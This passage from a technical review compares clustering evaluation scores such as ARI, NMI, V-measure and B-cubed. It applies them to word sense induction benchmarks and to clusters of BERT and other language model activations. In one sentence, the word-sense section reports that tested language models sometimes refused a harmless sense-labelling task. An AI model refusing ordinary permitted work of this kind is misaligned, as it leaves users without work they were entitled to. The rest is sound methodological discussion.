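They also distinguish two-sided comparisons, which randomise both groupings, from one-sided comparisons, which keep the labels as they are and randomise only the clustering. Both give the same result when sizes are fixed, but not under the other models. One-sided comparison suits external validation because the labels are given and only the clustering could have come out differently.

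The formula for the expected Rand index stays the same, and only q changes. With fixed sizes, it is the share of pairs that the actual clustering puts together. With a fixed number k, it is the share of all partitions into k clusters that put two given items together, which is close to 1/k in a large dataset. In the third model, the share is taken over all partitions, so q depends only on the number of items. These are the one-sided ARIs for the twelve words:

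| Clustering | Fixed sizes | Fixed number | All clusterings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: animals and tools | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| B: six pure pairs | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| C: four mixed triples | −0.28 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| D: singletons | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| E: one cluster | 0 | 0 | −1.10 |

A scores higher than B under the first two models and lower under the third. Gates and Ahn explain that the third model subtracts the same baseline from every clustering of the same items, so it ranks them in the same order as the uncorrected Rand index. It therefore favors many clusters, as the uncorrected index does, and even the singletons score above 0.

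Their tests on real data show that the choice of random model can matter. They ran k-means 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, and almost every run produced a different set of cluster sizes. The fixed-size ARI was consistently higher than the one-sided ARI with a fixed number of clusters, and the two ranked the ten best runs differently. They also applied hierarchical clustering to gene activity in 35 cancer studies. In seven studies, the clusters scored above chance under the fixed-size model but below chance under the one-sided model with a fixed number. In three others, the reverse was true. Some of the seven had a fixed-size ARI above 0.4, which many readers would take as moderate agreement.

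The fixed-size model can produce scores that are too high because every shuffled clustering has the same cluster sizes as the real one. If a method returns one huge cluster and many tiny ones, so does every shuffled clustering it is compared with, and the corrected score doesn't penalize the poor choice of sizes.

Gates and Ahn advise choosing the null model according to what the method holds fixed. Dalvi and colleagues cut their tree to get 1,000 clusters of BERT's activations, which fixed the number of clusters but not their sizes, so a one-sided comparison with a fixed number of clusters would be the natural choice. This model also has a flaw, because it treats every partition into 1,000 clusters as equally likely. Gates and Ahn acknowledge that real clusterings often have very uneven sizes and that a model reflecting this could be better. Klede et al., in *Impact of Random Models on Standardized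 Clustering Similarity*, have since combined these alternative models with standardisation, so that a score can account for both the spread and the method's constraints.

### When the correction itself fails

Lippitt and colleagues show that estimating a null model's properties from the data to make it more realistic can break the correction. They prove that an adjusted score averages 0 under the null model if the expected value and maximum used in the adjustment stay the same across all datasets the model could generate. The permutation model meets this condition because it takes the group sizes from the data and keeps them fixed. Gates and Ahn's other two models also meet it because they treat all allowed partitions as equally likely.

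Correction can fail when the null model takes proportions from the data and then lets them vary. Suppose a score is the number of items in the first group, and the null model assigns each item to a group at random, using the observed proportions. The expected number then always equals the observed number, so the standardised score is 0 for every dataset. If the score is instead the square of that number, its expected value exceeds the observed value whenever the count can vary, because the average of a square is larger than the square of the average. The adjusted score is then never positive, although it is supposed to average 0.

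Nobody would use these two scores to compare clusterings, and they don't show that the ARI would fail as badly under such a model. But Lippitt and colleagues point out that Scott's π, an established relative of Cohen's kappa, doesn't average exactly 0 under its own null model. So anyone who proposes a new null model based on the data has to check that the corrected score averages 0 under it.

### Two faults in normalised mutual information

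Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, treat mutual information as the number of bits saved when sending the labels to a receiver who already knows the clusters. Their approach doesn't average over random clusterings.

One way to send the labels is to send the contingency table first, then specify which of the labelings that fit the table is correct. Ordinary mutual information doesn't count the bits needed to send the table. When each cluster holds a single word, the table has one row per word, and each row shows that word's class. The table alone then determines all the labels, so mutual information reaches its maximum even though the clusters didn't help.

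The second fault is in the normalisation. NMI and V-measure divide by the mean of two entropies, one of which is the entropy of the clustering being evaluated, so the division can change which clustering ranks first. In the twelve-word example, the singletons share more information with the labels than A does (1.58 bits against 0.92), but A has the higher V-measure (0.73 against 0.61). The new ranking is better in this case, but Jerdee and colleagues argue that this is luck, because one fault partly cancels the other, and that normalisation should only rescale a measure.

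To correct this, they subtract the information needed to describe the contingency table, which gives the reduced mutual information. They then divide by the value for the labels compared with themselves, which is the same for every clustering. The score is asymmetric because it measures how much the clusters reveal about the labels but not the reverse.

Naming one of three equally common classes takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so labeling twelve items separately takes 19.0 bits. B's pairs are pure, so the sender names one class for each pair, which takes 9.5 bits and saves 9.5. A perfect clustering requires only three class names, which take 4.8 bits and save 14.3. B therefore scores 9.5/14.3 = 0.67. The singletons require twelve class names, so they save nothing and score 0. A is harder to calculate because one of its clusters is mixed, but with the encoding that Jerdee and colleagues use, it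 takes about 14.4 bits, saves 4.6 and scores 0.32.

So B now scores twice as high as A, whereas ARI and AMI rank A first. A word's cluster in B determines its class, while a word in A's animal cluster could be a bird or a fish. Ranking B first therefore makes sense if the goal is to test whether a method's clusters contain the information in a label scheme. But a test of whether the method divides things up as people do should penalize splitting every class in two more heavily.

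Jerdee and colleagues tested six versions of mutual information on community detection, which means dividing a network into groups of closely connected nodes. They generated networks with known groups and compared the three best-performing algorithms. Two of these were the same algorithm with different settings, one of which produced many more groups. All six measures ranked the same algorithm first for large networks with clear groups. Elsewhere, ordinary NMI mostly scored the many-group setting highest, even where that setting greatly overestimated the true number of groups, while the new measure scored the other setting highest. Where the groups were too faint for any algorithm to be expected to find, most of the measures were negative, but NMI was still positive for the many-group setting, as if it had found something.

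Changing only the normalisation made the problem worse, because ordinary mutual information divided by the entropy of the labels is homogeneity, which is 1 when every item has its own cluster. Jerdee and colleagues also criticise AMI because most shuffles produce evenly mixed tables, which are very unlike those from a reasonably good clustering. In their tests, though, AMI and the reduced measure gave similar results, so for most purposes avoiding uncorrected NMI matters more than choosing between the two.

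### Full marks for nested clusterings

The hierarchical ARI that Lippitt and colleagues describe is another score whose average of 0 can mislead. It gives a perfect score to A, B and the clustering that joins only "owl" and "crane". Two words picked at random belong to the same class 27 per cent of the time, so joining one random pair would get a perfect score that often and −0.375 otherwise. These scores average exactly 0 but vary widely.

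The number of matched pairs is 5.1 standard deviations above chance for A, 3.8 for B and only 1.6 for the single pair. A standardised score shows this difference, so it is useful to report alongside the hierarchical ARI.

### What to report

Changing the index, maximum or null model can reverse the order of A and B, so a score is hard to interpret unless the report names all three. "AMI with the arithmetic mean as its maximum, under the permutation model" is enough for someone else to reproduce the score. If the null model is not the permutation model, the report should also state whether the comparison was one-sided.

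The number of clusters needs similar care. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one language model sorted the papers into an average of 28 categories per survey, twice as many as the experts used. Of the seven models compared, it had the highest homogeneity, 0.87, and the lowest ARI, 0.22. In a separate test on 15 surveys, the researchers made an older model use the experts' number of categories. Its ARI rose from 0.13 to 0.21, while its homogeneity fell from 0.74 to 0.63. A comparison at a single setting would not have separated a model's ability to sort papers from its preference for small categories.

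A better approach is to report the score over a range of cluster counts. Suppose a hierarchical method first joins the twelve words into the six pairs of B, then into birds, fish and tools, and then into the two clusters of A:

| Number of clusters | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.52 | 0 |
| AMI | 0 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |

A researcher who looked only at the six-cluster cut would report an ARI of 0.42 and miss that the same tree contains the human categories exactly.

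On real data, the peak may depend on the index. Lim divided a network of 217 office workers into varying numbers of communities and compared them with the workers' 12 departments. An earlier version of the reduced mutual information was highest at 4 communities, AMI and ARI at 10, and NMI at 17. Choosing the peak also uses the labels to tune the method, which reintroduces selection bias. One safeguard is to shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole search each time, and compare the real peak with the peaks from the shuffled labels.

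## Word senses: scores that reward one cluster or one per example

Research on word senses has long used scores that depend on the number of clusters. In word sense induction, a system receives sentences that all contain the same word and groups them by meaning, without a dictionary. Given sentences about animal mice and computer mice, it should return two groups. Researchers then compare the groups with dictionary senses that annotators assigned to the same sentences.

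One aim of word sense induction is to find senses that dictionaries lack. *Evaluating Word Sense Induction and Disambiguation Methods* (Klapaftis and Manandhar, 2013) gives the example of "snood", which WordNet lists only as an ornamental hair net but which is also the name of a puzzle video game. The paper also notes that no system in a 2007 shared evaluation scored higher than a baseline that put all the uses of each word in one cluster.

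### The 2010 competition

SemEval is a series of competitions in which teams run their systems on the same data. *SemEval-2010 Task 14* (Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues, 2010) covered 50 nouns and 50 verbs. Systems learned the words' senses from about 880,000 web passages, then sorted 8,915 new passages from news sources by sense. Annotators had given the words in these new passages an average of 3.79 senses each. The organisers scored 26 systems with the V-measure and the pair F-score.

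In the twelve-word example, the V-measure was too high for singletons, and the pair F-score was too high for one big cluster. Both problems appeared in the competition.

The organisers published two baselines. One put all examples of a word in a single cluster, and the other divided them randomly into four groups. *Duluth-WSI* (Pedersen, 2010) added random divisions into more groups and reported the organisers' later test of putting each example in its own cluster. Scores are out of 100.

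| System or baseline | Clusters per word | V-measure | Pair F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 1 | 0 | 63.5 |
| Duluth-WSI-SVD-Gap | 1.02 | 0 | 63.3 |
| KCDC-PT | 1.5 | 1.9 | 61.8 |
| Random, 4 groups | 4 | 4.4 | 31.9 |
| Duluth-WSI | 4.15 | 9.0 | 41.1 |
| Random, 10 groups | 10 | 8.6 | 16.1 |
| Hermit | 10.78 | 16.2 | 26.7 |
| UoY | 11.54 | 15.7 | 49.8 |
| Random, 50 groups | 50 | 23.2 | 2.3 |
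| One cluster per example | about 89 | 31.7 | 0 |

Hermit came first on V-measure and second to last on the pair F-score. Duluth-WSI-SVD-Gap, which almost always returned a single cluster, came last on V-measure and first on the pair F-score. Across the 26 systems, the average number of clusters has a rank correlation of 0.84 with V-measure and −0.68 with the pair F-score. No system beat putting all of a word's examples in one cluster on the pair F-score, and randomly dividing the examples into 33 groups beat every system on V-measure.

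The systems had still learned something. Hermit's V-measure is nearly twice that of a random division into ten groups, and UoY's pair F-score is three times that of such a division. The rankings didn't show this because they didn't compare systems with random groupings of similar size.

A third evaluation used 80 per cent of the test passages to learn which sense each cluster usually represented, then predicted the senses in the rest. The best system scored 62.4, while using one cluster per word scored 58.7 and assigning passages randomly to four clusters scored 57.3, so this test barely separated good systems from random ones. Manandhar and colleagues concluded that the field lacked unbiased measures.

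### B-cubed and the 2013 repair

Jurgens and Klapaftis (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 13*, replaced both scores. One replacement builds on B-cubed, which Bagga and Baldwin introduced in 1998. B-cubed scores each item separately and then averages. If K(e) is the cluster that contains item e, and C(e) is its category:

precision of e = |K(e) ∩ C(e)|/|K(e)|
recall of e = |K(e) ∩ C(e)|/|C(e)|

An item's precision is the share of its cluster that belongs to its category, and its recall is the share of its category that is in its cluster. The final score, B-cubed F, is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Suppose ten sentences contain "mouse", eight about the animal and two about the device. If all ten go in one cluster, each animal sentence has a precision of 0.8 and each device sentence 0.2, for an average of 0.68. Every sentence has a recall of 1, so B-cubed F is 0.81.

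The 2013 task also allowed a single use of a word to have several senses with different weights. In "I ask because", for example, "ask" could mean putting a question or addressing a person. The organisers therefore devised "fuzzy" versions of B-cubed and NMI that compare weights. They tested seven sense induction systems on 4,664 passages covering 50 target words.

Each trivial baseline still came first on one score. One cluster per word scored 62.3 on fuzzy B-cubed, where the best system scored 48.3, and one cluster per example scored 7.1 on fuzzy NMI, where the best system scored 6.5. Jurgens and Klapaftis pointed out that each baseline scored 0 on the other measure, while the systems did reasonably on both. Later researchers combined the two scores in a geometric mean, which is 0 for both baselines, so neither comes first. But the mean doesn't help to interpret a system that fails to beat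 each baseline on the score where that baseline does best.

Ordinary B-cubed never gives a trivial clustering 0, because each item counts as correctly grouped with itself. *BCubed Revisited* (van Heusden, Kamps and Marx, 2022) leaves the item itself out, as the 2013 version did. In a test on 75 sequences of pages that had to be divided into documents, this change lowered the score for giving each page its own cluster from 0.34 to 0.10. It lowered the score for one big cluster only from 0.34 to 0.31, so it does little about the baseline that matters most for word senses.

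### The adjusted Rand index

Correcting for chance stops a score from rewarding either trivial baseline, a single cluster for all examples or one cluster per example. Ustalov, Teslenko and colleagues (2018), in *An Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation System for Under-Resourced Languages*, switched from V-measure to ARI because V-measure favoured one cluster per sentence. On 36 Russian words, both baselines scored 0.00 and the best system averaged 0.23, which is low but clearly above them.

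ARI has a different problem with words that have only one sense. All pairs of uses then share a sense, so every clustering has exactly the number of matched pairs expected by chance. Splitting off one use out of a hundred gives an ARI of 0, the same as putting each use in its own cluster. Putting all the uses in a single cluster makes the formula 0/0, which conventionally counts as 1. ARI is therefore always 0 or 1 for these words, which are common in ordinary text.

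### Four tests of a score

In 2008, Enrique Amigó and colleagues proposed four tests for choosing among scores. Each test compares two clusterings and requires the better one to score higher. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, reran them on seven scores, including these three:

| Test | What should score higher | Pair F | V-measure | B-cubed F |
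|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | splitting a mixed cluster by category | 0.47 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.64 → 0.69 |
| Completeness | merging clusters of the same category | 0.47 → 0.53 | 0.57 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.72 |
| Rag bag | putting a stray item in a mixed cluster instead of a pure one | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| Size versus quantity | one small error in a large category instead of many in small ones | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.93 |

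Only B-cubed F passes all four tests. The rag bag test starts with a pure cluster of four items and a mixed cluster of four items from four different categories. If a stray item joins the pure cluster, the precision of its four original members falls from 1 to 4/5, and average precision over the nine items is 0.49. If it joins the mixed cluster, the precision of the pure cluster's members stays at 1 and the average is 0.56. The pair F-score is the same in both cases, because the stray item gains four wrong partners either way.

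In the last test, splitting four two-item categories breaks four correct pairs, as does removing one item from a five-item category, so the pair counts are again identical. ARI depends on the same counts, so it also fails both tests.

None of the four tests asks whether a trivial clustering scores low, however. Suppose a system separates the two device sentences from the eight animal sentences, but also divides the animal sentences into four about laboratory mice and four about mice in houses:

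| Clustering of "mouse" | V-measure | Pair F | B-cubed F | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0 |
| One cluster per sentence | 0.36 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Laboratory, house, device | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The third clustering never mixes the animal and the device in one cluster, yet it has a lower B-cubed F score than a single cluster containing every use. When one sense accounts for most uses, splitting that sense lowers the score more than missing the rare one.

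### Words with natural frequencies

Mosolova and colleagues chose B-cubed F for a new dataset, SemCor-WSI. They objected that the SemEval organisers had picked mostly ambiguous words, so systems never had to discover which words were ambiguous. SemCor is a collection of texts in which annotators tagged words with WordNet senses. They randomly selected nouns, verbs and adjectives that occur at least twice in SemCor and kept all their uses. The development half contains 15,308 uses of 1,271 words, with an average of 1.94 senses per word, and the test half is similar.

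They tested two kinds of specialised system, PolyLM and LSDP, and three language models. PolyLM learns a separate vector for each possible sense of a word. LSDP uses BERT to predict which words could replace the target word in each sentence, then clusters the sentences by their substitutes. Each language model received all the sentences for a word and was told to assign a sense to each one.

| System or baseline | 2013 data, fuzzy B-cubed | 2010 data, B-cubed F | SemCor-WSI, B-cubed F | SemCor-WSI, NMI |
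|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLM large | 66.7 | 49.2 | 73.0 | 33.6 |
| LSDP | 64.1 | 52.8 | 71.0 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 47.7 | 66.9 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.2 | 49.6 | 64.2 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 49.6 | 59.7 | 19.4 |
| One cluster per word | 61.2 | 64.1 | 73.6 | 28.1 |
| One cluster per example | 0 | 8.0 | 24.1 | 20.7 |

On SemCor-WSI, no system beat assigning one cluster per word on B-cubed F, although three did on NMI. On the 2010 data, the winner also depended on the score. PolyLM large had the highest V-measure, LSDP the highest pair F-score, one cluster per example the highest NMI, and one cluster per word the highest B-cubed F.

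All three language models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what newer models can do. Some of their errors were unrelated to word meaning. The Llama models tended to lose track of the task after about 300 sentences, and all three models sometimes refused the task or asked for a list of senses.

Mosolova and colleagues also clustered BERT's activations for each word, which is closest to how interpretability researchers look for concepts. The larger BERT scored 71.1 with hierarchical clustering. Adding up to 150 unlabelled sentences per word from Wikibooks raised this to 73.6, matching the baseline of one cluster per word. On the test half, the same method scored 74.0 and the baseline 74.4. They did not test whether such small differences were statistically significant, so it is safer to say that clustering did not beat the baseline than that it lost.

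### Failed discovery or a one-sided reference?

The baseline scores well partly because some words have only one sense, and one cluster is the perfect answer for them. One cluster per word scores 0 on NMI for any word with several senses and 1 for a word with one, so the baseline's 28.1 on SemCor-WSI comes entirely from single-sense words. If the researchers weighted the NMI average by number of uses, as they did for B-cubed, about 28 per cent of the uses belong to such words. The baseline's B-cubed F on the remaining words would average about 63, close to its scores on the 2010 and 2013 data.

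So single-sense words add about ten points to the baseline, and the other 63 come from ambiguous words that mostly occur in one sense, like "mouse" in the example.

Results for verbs support this explanation. Verbs in the dataset have about 2.4 senses on average, and the baseline of one cluster per word scores only 65.7 on them, below PolyLM large at 68.5 and Llama 3.3 70B at 68.7. Adjectives have about 1.7 senses, and the same baseline scored 80.0 on them. No system came close to beating it.

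The methods also fail at discovery itself, because they are bad at recognising that a word has only one sense. The hierarchical method chose the number of clusters by silhouette, which requires at least two clusters, so it had to split every word with three or more uses, even those with a single sense. Giving the method the number of senses listed in Wiktionary helped in almost every comparison, and raised the score from 73.8 to 75.7 in the best configuration. That configuration, which also used Wiktionary to train BERT and to force some example sentences into the same cluster, reached 76.0 on the test half. It was the only system the researchers ran there that beat one cluster per word, but it relied on a dictionary for the number of senses and so wasn't discovering them on its own.

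### Letting annotators choose the senses

All these scores rely on the dictionary to divide each word correctly, but there is often no single right answer to how finely a lexicographer should divide a word. Klapaftis and Manandhar cite "drug", which one lexical database defines as a chemical that affects the nervous system. In a medical text, it may be useful to separate medicines from illegal narcotics, but a system that did so would lose points. Annotators also find the distinctions hard to apply. In the 2013 task, Jurgens and Klapaftis measured their own agreement on a sample with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.504 overall, and ranged from 0.903 for "number" to 0 for "win".

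Herman and Jakubíček (2024), in *ShadowSense*, argue that a fixed list of senses defeats the purpose of the task, since a system gets no credit for finding a new sense or a better division. They chose 24 ambiguous English words and 25 Czech ones and collected up to 150 collocations (word combinations such as "football club") for each. Ten annotators for English and five for Czech then grouped the collocations into as many senses as they liked.

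The annotators did not need to use the same senses, because the score only considers pairs. For each pair of uses, r is the share of annotators who put them together. Herman and Jakubíček propose two scores. The first drops every pair for which r is between 0.25 and 0.75. The second keeps those pairs but gives each pair a weight:

w = 2 × |0.5 − r|

If eight of ten annotators put two uses together, r is 0.8 and the weight is 0.6. If they split evenly, the weight is 0. Annotators agree on most pairs for "bark" because they easily separate trees from dogs, but they disagree on many pairs for "club", such as whether a golf club and a football club belong together. Both scores then correct for chance with a formula similar to the ARI, so putting all uses of a word in one cluster scores about 0.

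They tested three systems. One returned a single cluster for most words and scored −0.004 on both measures, although it had scored 0.572 on the 2013 data with fuzzy B-cubed. BertWSI did best, with 0.757 and 0.761. Mosolova and colleagues call this method LSDP. It did worse than one cluster per word on SemCor-WSI, but given its scores here, that result does not mean it cannot find senses.

But ShadowSense is also an easier test in some ways. All its words are ambiguous, unclear pairs count for little or nothing, and a collocation usually points strongly to one sense. Its human groupings are not equally reliable across languages. English annotators used an average of 8.1 senses per word and had a mean pairwise Rand index of 0.82, while Czech annotators used 3.6 and had 0.91. If these figures are not corrected for chance, the English one is only slightly above the 0.78 that random groupings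 into eight equal senses would reach. The chance level is probably lower, though, because real senses are less equal in size. Mosolova and colleagues leave for future work a dataset that combines natural word frequencies with senses not drawn from a fixed list.

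## BERT's word clusters and grammatical tags

Word sense induction groups the uses of one word at a time. Finding concepts that many words share requires clustering different words together, as Dalvi and colleagues did when they grouped BERT activations into 1,000 clusters. They counted a cluster as matching a human label if at least 90 per cent of its tokens carried that label. This rule is easy to apply to many label schemes, and several later studies adopted it. But it doesn't measure what share of the label's tokens fall in the cluster, and it doesn't correct for matches that occur by chance.

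### Matches in BERT's last layer

Hierarchical clustering needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 activations, so the researchers had to be selective about the words they kept. They discarded words that occurred only once or more than ten times, along with closed-class words such as "the" and "of". These are the matches for the last layer:

| Label scheme | Clusters matched, out of 1,000 |
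|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Letter case | 229 |
| Semantic tags (such as person or quantity) | 96 |
| CCG supertags (how a word combines with its neighbours) | 87 |
| Phrase chunks (such as the start of a noun phrase) | 63 |
| WordNet | 39 |
| First word of the sentence | 35 |
| Shared letter sequence | 20 |
| LIWC | 15 |
| Suffix | 5 |

These counts overlap, because a cluster of surnames can match "proper noun", "person" and "capitalised". A match therefore doesn't show which property caused the words to cluster. A follow-up study, *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), found that more than 98 per cent of the clusters matching letter case consisted of named entities, so the words may have clustered because they were names, which are usually capitalised anyway.

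Dalvi and colleagues also merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, such as noun and verb. The share of matched clusters rose from 30 to 50 per cent, and they concluded that BERT had learned coarser categories than the standard tags. But merging tags can never remove a match, since a cluster in which 90 per cent of the tokens are singular nouns is also at least 90 per cent nouns. The share therefore could not have fallen, so only the size of the increase is informative.

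### Seven models and the choice of 1,000 clusters

Sajjad and colleagues applied the same method to every layer of seven models, including two multilingual ones. The share of clusters that matched at least one scheme ranged from 44 per cent in XLNet to 72 per cent in the multilingual XLM-R. Averaged over layers, the original part-of-speech tags matched 13 to 26 per cent of clusters, and coarse tags 39 to 53 per cent.

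Multilingual models such as XLM-R break words into smaller pieces, and the words in many of their clusters have only a sequence of letters in common. XLM-R's high total therefore does not mean that it encodes the most grammar.

WordNet matched 11 to 21 per cent of clusters and LIWC 5 to 16 per cent, far more than in BERT's last layer. Both lexicons matched best in the early layers, while grammatical tags did better in the middle and later ones. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to the lexicons giving a word the same label in every sentence, whereas its part of speech can change with context.

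The researchers first tried to choose the number of clusters, K, with the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding clusters stops reducing the spread within them much. They found no such point, and the silhouette score was highest at only ten clusters. They then tried values from 200 to 1,600 and chose 1,000 as a compromise between a few huge clusters and many tiny ones. The trends across layers were similar with 600 clusters, but the percentages of matched clusters could still differ.

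Sajjad and colleagues note that a cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches "adjective", so many small clusters would give high but wrong scores. This example also clears up an inconsistency in the paper. The printed formula divides the overlap by the size of the human category, so a match would require a cluster to contain 90 per cent of all adjectives. The example makes sense only if the overlap is divided by the size of the cluster.

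### Pure clusters, scattered categories

The rule divides by the cluster's size, so it sets a threshold for homogeneity and ignores completeness. A cluster of twelve nouns and eight verbs matches neither tag, but splitting it into nouns and verbs produces two matches. Splitting the nouns again produces a third, even though it separates words with the same tag.

Most of a model's clusters can match a syntactic label even when many labels have no matching cluster. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, divided the activations of CodeBERT, a model trained on computer code, into 350 clusters and compared them with the syntactic labels that a parser assigns to code. At the 90 per cent threshold, 328 clusters matched a label, but they covered only 36 labels, half of those available, with an average of about nine clusters per matched label.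 After the model was trained to recognise programming languages, 295 clusters still matched a label, but they covered only 21 labels.

Sharma and colleagues report coverage, the share of labels matched, alongside the share of clusters matched. This is an improvement, but one small pure cluster is enough to cover a label even if the rest of its tokens are scattered across mixed clusters.

### How often a random cluster matches

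Suppose a label applies to a share p of all tokens, and a cluster consists of n tokens drawn independently at random. The chance that it matches the label is a binomial sum over every count j that reaches the threshold:

Pr(match) = Σ (n choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for all j from 0.9n to n

With ten tokens, at least nine must carry the label. For a label that covers 30 per cent of tokens:

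10 × 0.3⁹ × 0.7 + 0.3¹⁰ = 0.000138 + 0.000006 = 0.000144

or about once in 7,000 tries. For a label that covers 80 per cent:

10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ = 0.268 + 0.107 = 0.376

or about 38 per cent of the time. The same pass mark is therefore very strict for a rare label and lenient for a common one.

| Tokens in the cluster | Label covers 30% | Label covers 60% | Label covers 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
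| 2 | 9% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 8% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5% | 38% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 0.4% | 21% |

(The chance in the last column rises between five and ten tokens because a cluster of ten can include one exception and a cluster of five cannot.)

Merging labels makes chance matches more common. If two labels each cover 30 per cent of tokens, a random cluster of ten has about one chance in 3,500 of matching either. If they are merged into one label that covers 60 per cent, the chance rises to one in 22. This effect could explain some of BERT's rise from 30 to 50 per cent, especially among small clusters.

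The average cluster in BERT had 210 tokens, but that may not be enough to rule out chance matches, because the tokens are not independent. They include repeated occurrences of the same words, which tend to have similar activations and the same tag. If the tokens were independent, a random cluster of that size would match a label covering 80 per cent of the tokens less than once in 2,000 tries.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured this tendency in six language models, using words that occur in two grammatical categories, such as "walk" as a noun and a verb. The identity of the word accounted for 19 to 38 per cent of the variation between tokens, and the category for 1 to 3 per cent. Since clustering responds to the largest sources of variation, it will often group a word's occurrences together.

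In the extreme case, a cluster of 210 tokens contains 21 words with ten occurrences each, and every word always has the same tag. The cluster then behaves like 21 independent draws, of which 19 must carry the label for a match. The chance of a match is 18 per cent for a label that covers 80 per cent of words, and still negligible for one that covers 30 per cent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain many matches with fine tags, except in small clusters, but it is a more serious concern for a broad category such as "noun".

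A better baseline would shuffle the tags among words while keeping all occurrences of a word together, then count the matches again. This would preserve the repeated words and the cluster sizes. A chance-corrected index such as AMI would also penalize needless splitting, but its usual null model shuffles tokens one by one, so it has the same problem with repeated words.

Experimental evidence also suggests that chance doesn't explain all the matches. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) raised the threshold to 95 per cent and counted only clusters with more than five different words. In the original BERT, at most 23 per cent of a layer's clusters matched a part of speech. The figure reached about 84 per cent after further training to tag parts of speech, but fell below 5 per cent in the last layers when BERT was instead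 trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. Each comparison clustered the same text with the original and retrained models, so the labels were equally common in both. Unless the cluster sizes changed greatly, the differences reflect how the activations are organised.

### What the unmatched clusters contain

Half of BERT's 1,000 clusters matched none of the coarse parts of speech. Most of these may still be meaningful, because annotators rejected only 13 per cent of their sample as meaningless, or about 130 of the 1,000 if the sample was representative. Even if all 130 were unmatched, about 370 of the 500 unmatched clusters would still make sense to a person, though people readily find meaning in such groups.

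Other clusters correspond to human categories at a different level of detail. One unmatched cluster contained several verb forms, so no single verb tag covered 90 per cent of its words, although the coarse tag "verb" would fit. Annotators found that 142 of 187 neighbouring pairs of clusters made sense when combined, which also suggests that some clusters are parts of larger human categories.

A cluster that is finer than the labels usually goes unnoticed because it still counts as a match. BERT's separate clusters of percentages and sums of money, for example, count as two matches. The annotators did record such distinctions, and 152 of their 174 labels concerned meaning, often narrow topics such as ice hockey or places in Germany.

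The remaining clusters combine meaning, form and position in ways that no single scheme captures at any level. One contains geopolitical names and their related adjectives, which a part-of-speech scheme separates. Another contains people's names that are capitalised and come first in the sentence. A third groups "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", which reflects a social stereotype.

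Sajjad and colleagues tried to account for mixed clusters by letting several part-of-speech tags reach the 90 per cent threshold together. In the version of BERT that distinguishes capitals, 13 per cent of clusters needed one tag and another 25 per cent needed two or three. But combined tags cover more tokens, which makes chance matches more likely, as with coarse tags. A combination such as "nouns, adjectives and past-tense verbs" also explains little about what the words in a cluster have in common.

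Such cases need human judgement. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) presents an annotation platform meant to make that judgement easier. The platform shows people a cluster's words, the sentences they came from and a web search. It also labels clusters automatically by matching them with existing schemes. This saves work, but the automatic labels may influence annotators who see them, so their answers would not be an independent check on the matching.

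### Larger language models

Because forcing every token into a cluster has drawbacks, some researchers use other methods. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm that forms clusters only where activations are dense and leaves out the other tokens as noise. Across nine models, the median share of tokens in a cluster was 45 per cent, falling from about 65 per cent in early layers to 40 per cent in later ones. A language model then labeled the clusters of two models, Llama and Qwen, each with about 8 billion parameters. It classed 45 per cent of Llama's clusters as syntactic and 46 per cent as semantic, compared with 53 and 40 per cent of Qwen's. Clusters that mixed the two became more common in later layers. These figures are not an external check, because the labeling model was given the clusters before it assigned the labels.

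In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested instead whether a model relies on the concepts. They removed a concept's direction from the activation used to make a prediction and measured how much the model's confidence changed. In toxic comment detection with Llama-2-7B, confidence changed by 0.08 for concepts from hierarchical clustering, 0.05 for those from k-means and 0.12 for those from their own method, which learns a fixed set of reference vectors. This tests a concept's causal relevance, which tag matching doesn't, but it doesn't show whether the concept corresponds to a human category.

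*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested whether parts of speech predict the SAE features that fire on a large share of tokens. Even coarse tags predicted them poorly, but a single broader category of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted many such features in early layers with an AUC of about 0.8. For a yes-or-no label, AUC averages how often the label is present when the feature fires and how often it is absent when the feature does not fire. An unrelated label scores 0.5 however common it is, so a broad category doesn't score higher just because it covers more words.

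In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used human-checked tags and an SAE with 131,072 features trained on Llama-3-8B. They trained a classifier to recognise each tag from the features, then grouped the most useful features for each tag, adding more until at least one fired on 95 per cent of the tag's tokens. The groups contained 498 features in total. To test how much the classifier relied on memorising words, they gave each word a random tag. Accuracy fell from 88 to 54 per cent, so word identity explains only part of the result.

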